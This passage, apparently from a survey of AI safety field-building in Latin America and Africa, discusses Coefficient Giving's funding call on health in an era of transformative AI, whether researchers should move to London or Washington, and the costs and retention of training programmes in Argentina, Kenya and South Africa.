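In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* puts the budget at $10–30 million. The survey's author believes that Coefficient has spent about $800,000 on building up safety work in Latin America, so even $10 million would be more than 12 times as much.

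Deena Mousa, the Coefficient programme officer who announced the call, describes several possible futures. AI might do decades of medical research in a few years, leaving regulators and clinics as the bottleneck. It might create enough wealth to end poverty, but without the gains being shared. Or it might stop other countries from growing richer the way India did, as companies automate remote services and move factories home. She expects poorer countries to be especially vulnerable to the harms and badly placed to get the benefits. The call is also open to projects about rich countries.

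Coefficient wanted people to prepare for these futures, for example by speeding up drug approval or planning for lost jobs, rather than build new AI tools for health. It was keen to start new organisations. It would judge each grant by the expected improvement in health and income, asking who benefits, by how much, at what cost and compared with what. Preventing a catastrophe would improve both, but a project that slightly lowers the chance of a rare disaster is hard to defend on those terms against one that gets a new malaria drug to patients two years sooner.

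Coefficient seems to divide its work by the kind of good it hopes to do, which seems to determine where its money goes. The safety side funds work in poorer countries, but its visible grants there, such as those for BAISH's student groups and research scholarship, are for finding and training people. The wellbeing side pays to help those countries cope. A Nigerian team that wanted to train officials to handle AI-assisted attacks might get funding from neither, because its results would be hard to measure in years of healthy life and it wouldn't produce frontier researchers.

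The division makes sense for a funder that wants to compare similar work. It also answers part of Oladimeji's complaint, because funding for work on everyday harm need not come out of the safety budget. Groups working on both would benefit from submitting a separate proposal for each.

### Whether to move to Washington or London

A researcher in Lagos or Bogotá who worries about misalignment has little chance of changing how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its models. If she can get a job near the people who make those decisions, she should probably take it. Someone who had looked at careers for young people in Chile made this argument in reply to the Latin American survey. They wrote with regret that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, the UK or the EU, and that people who prefer to work locally seldom have a strong case that doing so does more good.

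Some programmes openly prepare people for careers abroad. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, which is separate from AI Safety Nigeria, describes doing this for Nigerians in *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety*. The hub also wants to bring foreign training courses to Nigeria so that people can take them without travelling.

Citizenship rules weaken the argument for moving abroad, which usually relies on the influence of American officials, because a Nigerian can seldom become one. At a think tank, university or company, she would compete with many other applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a job in London has 5 units of influence and one in Abuja has 1, and that nobody else would take the Abuja job. If the next-best applicant in London would do 90% as well as her, moving adds 0.5 units and staying adds 1. If the next-best applicant would do only half as well, moving adds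 2.5. An exceptional researcher should therefore move, while a merely good one may do more at home.

Training is also cheaper in these countries. BAISH gives the terms of the Argentine scholarship on its website, and AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* breaks down the costs in Cape Town. According to ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA wanted to bring its stipends into line with those of similar fellowships elsewhere.

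| Programme | Cost per trainee |
|---|---|
| Argentina, six months part-time | $3,600 stipend, plus computing |
| Kenya, seminar and research project | $3,500 stipend in 2024, later $12,000 |
| South Africa, three months | $20,500, including housing, travel and research managers |

BAISH would pay a senior employee $3,000 a month, so $1 million would cover that salary for nearly 28 years. Low salaries do little for large funders, which are short of staff rather than money, but they matter much more to a donor with $50,000.

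There is very little evidence on whether trained people stay in the field. BAISH's figures of five full-time jobs and more than 80 course participants suggest a rate of about 6%, but some of the five were directors who founded the group, and others might have found safety work without it. Nobody seems to have followed a group of trainees for several years, or compared them with similar people who were turned down. Programmes have also closed, including Latin America's two best-known routes into the field, Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and a fellowship in Mexico City. When the most experienced people leave, there may be nobody to run the next course.

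People who move abroad can still contribute at home. Cecil Abungu coordinates ILINA, a programme for people in Nairobi, while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, and he has a master's degree from Harvard, according to Institute for Law and AI's *Cecil Abungu*. Usman would lose more by leaving, because she has spent years earning the trust of 13 ministries and departments in one Nigerian state, and that trust would not help her in London.
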